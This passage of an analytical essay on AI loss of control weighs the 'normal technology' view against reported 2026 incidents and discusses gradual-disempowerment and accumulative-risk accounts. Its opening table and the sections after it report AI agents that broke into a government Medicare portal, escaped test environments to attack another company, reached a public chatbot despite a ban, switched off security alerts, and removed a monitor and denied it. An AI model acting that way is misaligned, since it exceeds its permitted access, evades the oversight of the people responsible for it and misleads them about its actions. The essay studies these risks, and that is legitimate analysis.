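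| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Research medical spending | The agent broke in and took non-public data | Aim | Nobody stepped in at the time; OpenAI found the breach weeks later |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Complete internal hacking tests | Agents left the test environment and attacked another company | Aim | Yes, after OpenAI discovered the attack |
| Research model, September 2026 | Search for information without internet access | It reached a public chatbot | Aim | Yes, but the automatic shutdown failed |
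| Repair agent, October 2026 | Fix a testing system and, during a search, send no messages | It switched off security alerts | Unclear | Yes, after OpenAI noticed |
| Migration agent, October 2026 | Move a program to match another version | It removed a monitor and denied it | Unclear | Yes, after OpenAI noticed |

In the table, "aim" means only that the agent could have done what people wanted, or at least stopped, but did something else. The Medicare agent was pursuing what somebody had asked for and ignored a limit that any human researcher would have understood. Nothing in these reports suggests that it had a secret plan. These agents were also unreliable in a different way from MiDAS, which was bad at finding fraud. Several of them were too good at gaining access they were not supposed to have.

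The October cases are hard to classify. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. The company suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. It is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

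If the repair agent simply read its instruction too broadly, its mistake resembles the paperclip errand. Narayanan and Kapoor expected such a system to fail first in some unimportant setting. In a sense it did, since fixing a testing system is routine work, but that work gave the agent the ability to switch off alerts meant to catch misbehaviour. The Korea Times also reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. Organisations can't move a system neatly from minor tasks to major ones if a minor task already includes access to something important.

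None of the incidents meets Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The harm was also limited. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent in the Medicare portal had seen patients' records, and that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the breach "completely unacceptable".

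The slow response is less reassuring. The agent broke into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September. The message went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. If the agent had set out to do lasting damage, it would have had nearly two months before anyone knew about the breach.

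Outsiders may also know of cases that a company has not reported. Kahn writes that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not commented.

Institutions did respond, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes placing evaluators from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, within the company. Australia plans to create a regulator that can penalise AI companies and to require them to report misaligned behaviour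 quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

All these measures followed a failure. Aviation became safe because people learned from accidents, and the same approach can work for AI as long as the accidents stay small enough to learn from. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks. The improvements that followed lasted about a month before another model escaped. The models also kept getting better at hacking, so OpenAI had to learn from each failure more quickly than from the one before.

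### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and more research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2 per cent reflected the astronomers' ignorance, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, an analyst who puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent is mostly describing events that have not happened yet, which no measurement can settle.

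*AI is Not Normal Technology* likens misalignment to nuclear war. It argues that the outcome will depend on billions of decisions about how to deploy AI, on people who misuse it and on behaviour that emerges only when systems are in use. It also argues that an unlikely risk can still deserve priority if the possible harm is enormous.

Each side is right about part of the risk. Researchers may be able to find out whether a given kind of training tends to produce power-seeking systems, much as astronomers found out where the asteroid YR4 was going. But they can't know today whether some company will be careless with such a system in 2030. Either part of the risk may be speculative without being small, and even a 2 per cent chance of an asteroid strike was a good reason to keep measuring.

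The incidents of 2026 are the kind of observations this definition calls for. They don't show that a catastrophe is likely, and nobody has reported that any of these agents sought power for its own sake. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that the fear of AI catastrophically misinterpreting commands relies on "dubious assumptions" about how people deploy technology. But since then, a capable agent asked to research medical spending has responded by breaking into a government website. This makes it harder to believe that the risk is zero, though it doesn't help much in estimating how large the risk is.

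### Personal agents

Narayanan and Kapoor said that very rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks would weaken their case, because regulators might not be able to act until it was too late. They had seen no examples of this by 2025 and suggested watching the rate of adoption. They also warned against confusing availability with use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but generally so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

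Personal agents, which act for one user over days or weeks, have since spread much faster than electricity did. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October 2026 that people in the United States and Canada had set up more than 10 million accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half, or roughly one for every forty people, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, in September for customers on its more expensive plans, and opened them to people paying $20 a month on 2 December. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects.

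These figures measure the number of accounts, not how much people use them or what they let an agent do, so they are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI also released its agents in stages, as it should according to the adoption argument. But the stages were less than three months apart, and the METR and Princeton tests suggest that agents at the time were still far from reliable on long or open-ended tasks.

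Such products also fit badly with the principle of least privilege, one of the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. This principle, taken from cybersecurity, is that every program should have only the access it needs for its task. A personal agent becomes more useful the more accounts it can reach, so its users always have a reason to give it more access than any single task requires.

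Most of an agent's mistakes will affect only its user. If each of 10 million agents made a serious mistake once in 10,000 days, there would be about 1,000 a day, scattered among unrelated people. A fault in a model they all share could be much worse, because it might cause the same mistake everywhere at once. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a version of this danger, in which one misbehaving agent with control of almost every consumer device destroys data on a vast scale. They think the real problem in that case is that one company has so much power.

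In their description of adoption, an organisation watches a system run errands and then decides whether to trust it with more. A company that makes a personal agent can run such tests, but millions of users decide how much access the agent gets, and each user sees only what it does in their own accounts.

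## Losing control when no system is pursuing a goal

When millions of people each decide how much to hand over to an AI agent, nobody decides how much society hands over in total. According to presupposition (d), people could lose control this way even if no AI system pursued a goal, as long as AI had large effects or held real power. A critic who thinks AI doesn't work can consistently accept this. But the losses of control that require the least from AI also tend to be the smallest.

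### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They add that the goals have to be plausible and can't be a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does.

An office heating system can illustrate the four aspects of control in this sense. The managers must be able to choose a temperature and change their minds. The system needs a working control loop, in which it measures the temperature, selects a response, carries it out and measures again. It also needs enough power for a blizzard as well as a mild day, a requirement the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, everyone's goals must be compatible, which they aren't if someone keeps opening the windows.

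Chin and colleagues describe how each aspect can fail and how AI can contribute:

| Aspect | How people lose it | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | They can't agree on a goal, or can't drop one that no longer makes sense | An organisation keeps an old goal because it would cost too much to replace the AI built for it |
| Control loop | They misread the situation, decide badly or act too late | Police arrest the wrong person because of faulty facial recognition |
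| Requisite variety | Problems are too big, too fast or too numerous | Courts can't check all the fake evidence that people make with AI |
| Goal alignment | Part of an organisation works against its aims | Air Canada's chatbot promised a discount that broke company policy |

In one of their scenarios, a government uses AI to watch its border with a country it distrusts. The system starts making too many errors to be reliable. The government feels it has lost control of the border, so it sends troops ready for battle while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring country sees this as aggression, and the two may end up in a war that neither wanted. The AI is faulty, pursues no goal and gains no power. But a broken radar could have had the same effect, so little in the scenario is specific to AI.

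A real case ended better. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month. It resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while staff took eleven. Klarna cut back on hiring, but service got worse, especially in unusual cases. Its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company started recruiting again. Klarna had lost some of its capacity to deal with customers' problems, but it could rebuild it. Chin and colleagues think this ability to recover matters most, since no organisation can prevent every failure.

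### An operator with the wrong picture

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from accident analysis. STAMP, Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when a system leaves the limits that keep it safe. The people in charge rely on a "process model", their beliefs about how the system behaves, and may give the wrong orders if those beliefs are wrong.

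STPA, the method based on this theory, has four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who controls what, and what information comes back to them.
3. List the unsafe control actions. These include failing to act, acting unnecessarily, acting at the wrong time and acting for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could cause each one.

Barrett and colleagues apply this to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The loss to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified. Human controllers check samples of the chats, including ones the agent did not flag. They also hear about plots from other sources, and they can change the agent's instructions or take it out of service. This can go wrong if the agent deceives its controllers,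 but even without deception, the controllers may miscalculate how often the agent makes mistakes, or their corrections may come too late.

Both could easily happen. Suppose, to take an invented example, that the agent reads 100,000 conversations, 20 of which contain a real plot, and misses 10 of the 20. If the controllers check 500 of the unflagged conversations at random, they have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding a missed plot. They will probably find none and conclude that the agent is excellent, because it misses half the plots while being wrong about very few conversations overall. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a missed plot, they would have to read about 26,000 conversations, and the agent was supposed to save them that work.

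Now suppose another source reveals that the suspects are using code words the agent doesn't recognise. The controllers write new instructions, but testing and approval take three weeks and the suspects change the words every two weeks, so each correction is out of date by the time it arrives.

The controllers can switch the agent off whenever they like, but the agent works so badly that they have lost control over whether anyone notices a plot. In the functionality critique, loss of control happens when AI works too well, which leaves out cases like this one.

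Switching the agent off may also be harder than it sounds. Barrett and colleagues point out that controllers who depend on an AI system may keep using it even when they know it makes mistakes. Organisations may relax their safety rules after a period without accidents, even though they may only have been lucky.

The method identifies ways a system could fail but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether it could be applied to a superintelligence. Their example is far from humanity losing control of its future.

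### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how a loss of control might reach that scale without any AI system seeking power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these institutions on their side in two ways. They make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and the institutions also depend on their work and thought.
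3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence, and the institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one institution spread to others. For example, companies can use their wealth to influence laws.
6. If enough institutions drift, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even struggle to survive.

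The second step matters most, because people rarely notice how much institutions depend on them. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order.

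Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI companies to today's "rentier states", which are funded largely by sources such as oil. Such states depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, so the source of a government's income doesn't fully determine how it treats people.

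The state could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may only shift the problem to the state, because citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

This argument doesn't depend on an AI system disobeying. A company could tell its AI to cut costs, and the AI could do exactly that. The argument would therefore still hold if presupposition (b) came true and developers could make AI systems carry out any objective they declared.

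### How well AI has to work

According to Kulveit and colleagues, the main cause of disempowerment would be "more competitive machine alternatives to humans" in almost every role. A machine can be competitive because it is cheap, even if it isn't very good, so their argument may depend less on AI working well than it seems to.

Suppose an employee costs £20 per case and gets 2 per cent of cases wrong, while an AI system costs £1 and gets 20 per cent wrong. If each mistake costs the employer £H, the AI is cheaper when

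1 + 0.20H < 20 + 0.02H,

which is true if H is less than about £106. A system that makes ten times as many mistakes can therefore replace people wherever mistakes are cheap for the employer. One example is the AI that the Netherlands used between 2013 and 2019 to flag benefits applicants as high-risk. It led to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families, who bore much of the cost.

AI can also weaken people's position before it can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make useless. Firms and workers could do this even if they are wrong about AI, so hype alone could cause some of the damage.

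Using AI may erode skills too. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then unexpectedly lost access to it. They then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 per cent. The experiment doesn't show that the effect lasts, but it suggests that going back to human workers could be harder than Klarna's experience implies.

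But the last step of the argument fails if AI is a poor substitute for people. If an army's robots keep breaking down, the government still needs soldiers. Partial automation can even strengthen workers' position for a while, because the tasks that AI can't do become more valuable. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do everything.

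So a person, a company or a government department can lose control of something important when AI that works badly has real power. For humanity to lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI would have to work well in nearly every important role, including those where mistakes have serious consequences. Raji and colleagues are right that this fear assumes AI works, but it doesn't assume that AI is hard to control or has aims of its own.

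### Harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a route that may need less capable AI. She distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her "perfect storm" as a combination of manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

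Small harms could matter so much because they can leave a society less able to survive shocks. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a shock big enough to make a society collapse. The chance of at least one such shock in ten years is about 10 per cent. If smaller harms weaken the society until the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance over ten years rises to about 65 per cent, even though the shocks themselves are no worse.

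*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and a "variable" level of AI competence. This seems right for Kasirzadeh's list, because manipulating voters takes some skill, but an unreliable system can damage trust by being wrong often enough.

Thousands of companies that use the same model may also make the same mistake at once, whereas human employees make different mistakes. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025.

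The accumulative account is hard to test because the final shock might be a war or a pandemic unrelated to AI, and it would be difficult to say how much AI had contributed to the collapse.

### Old failures under a new name

Chin and colleagues write that people lose control all the time, for example when they miss trains or when governments lose elections. People who fear losing control of AI have something much worse in mind, so a critic can fairly object that this definition makes the fear look well founded by giving ordinary failures a more alarming name. Chin and colleagues reply that it always matters who has lost control, and at what level. This helps to rank failures by importance, but it puts most of their real examples far below the loss of humanity's future, even though some were terrible for the people involved.

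Gradual disempowerment is harder to dismiss in this way, because no large institution has ever been able to do without people.

These accounts also leave out what made the original fear distinctive. Carlsmith singled out power-seeking AI because it might resist correction, whereas a faulty border monitor won't try to stop anyone from repairing it. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the resistance comes from people. Companies that profit from AI have reason to fight restrictions on it, and those that hold back may lose business to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so this kind of resistance can be overcome, at least while governments still need voters.

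Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios underestimate how much people will fight back. Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that makes the risks worse but doesn't allow for feedback that slows their growth, such as protest, political organisation or a change in public opinion of AI. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that pressure in one institution weakens the others, and that AI could help states predict and suppress unrest.

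Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, when strikes and elections still work. It is only partly comforting, because Jedlička expects that resistance could bring major social conflict, perhaps before advanced AI arrives.

Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously harms such as inequality, loss of trust and concentrated power, but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. This view is reasonable if AI spreads slowly and leaves people in charge, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Societies have survived many disruptive technologies, but their economies and armies still needed people, so that record is much weaker evidence about AI that could replace people in both.
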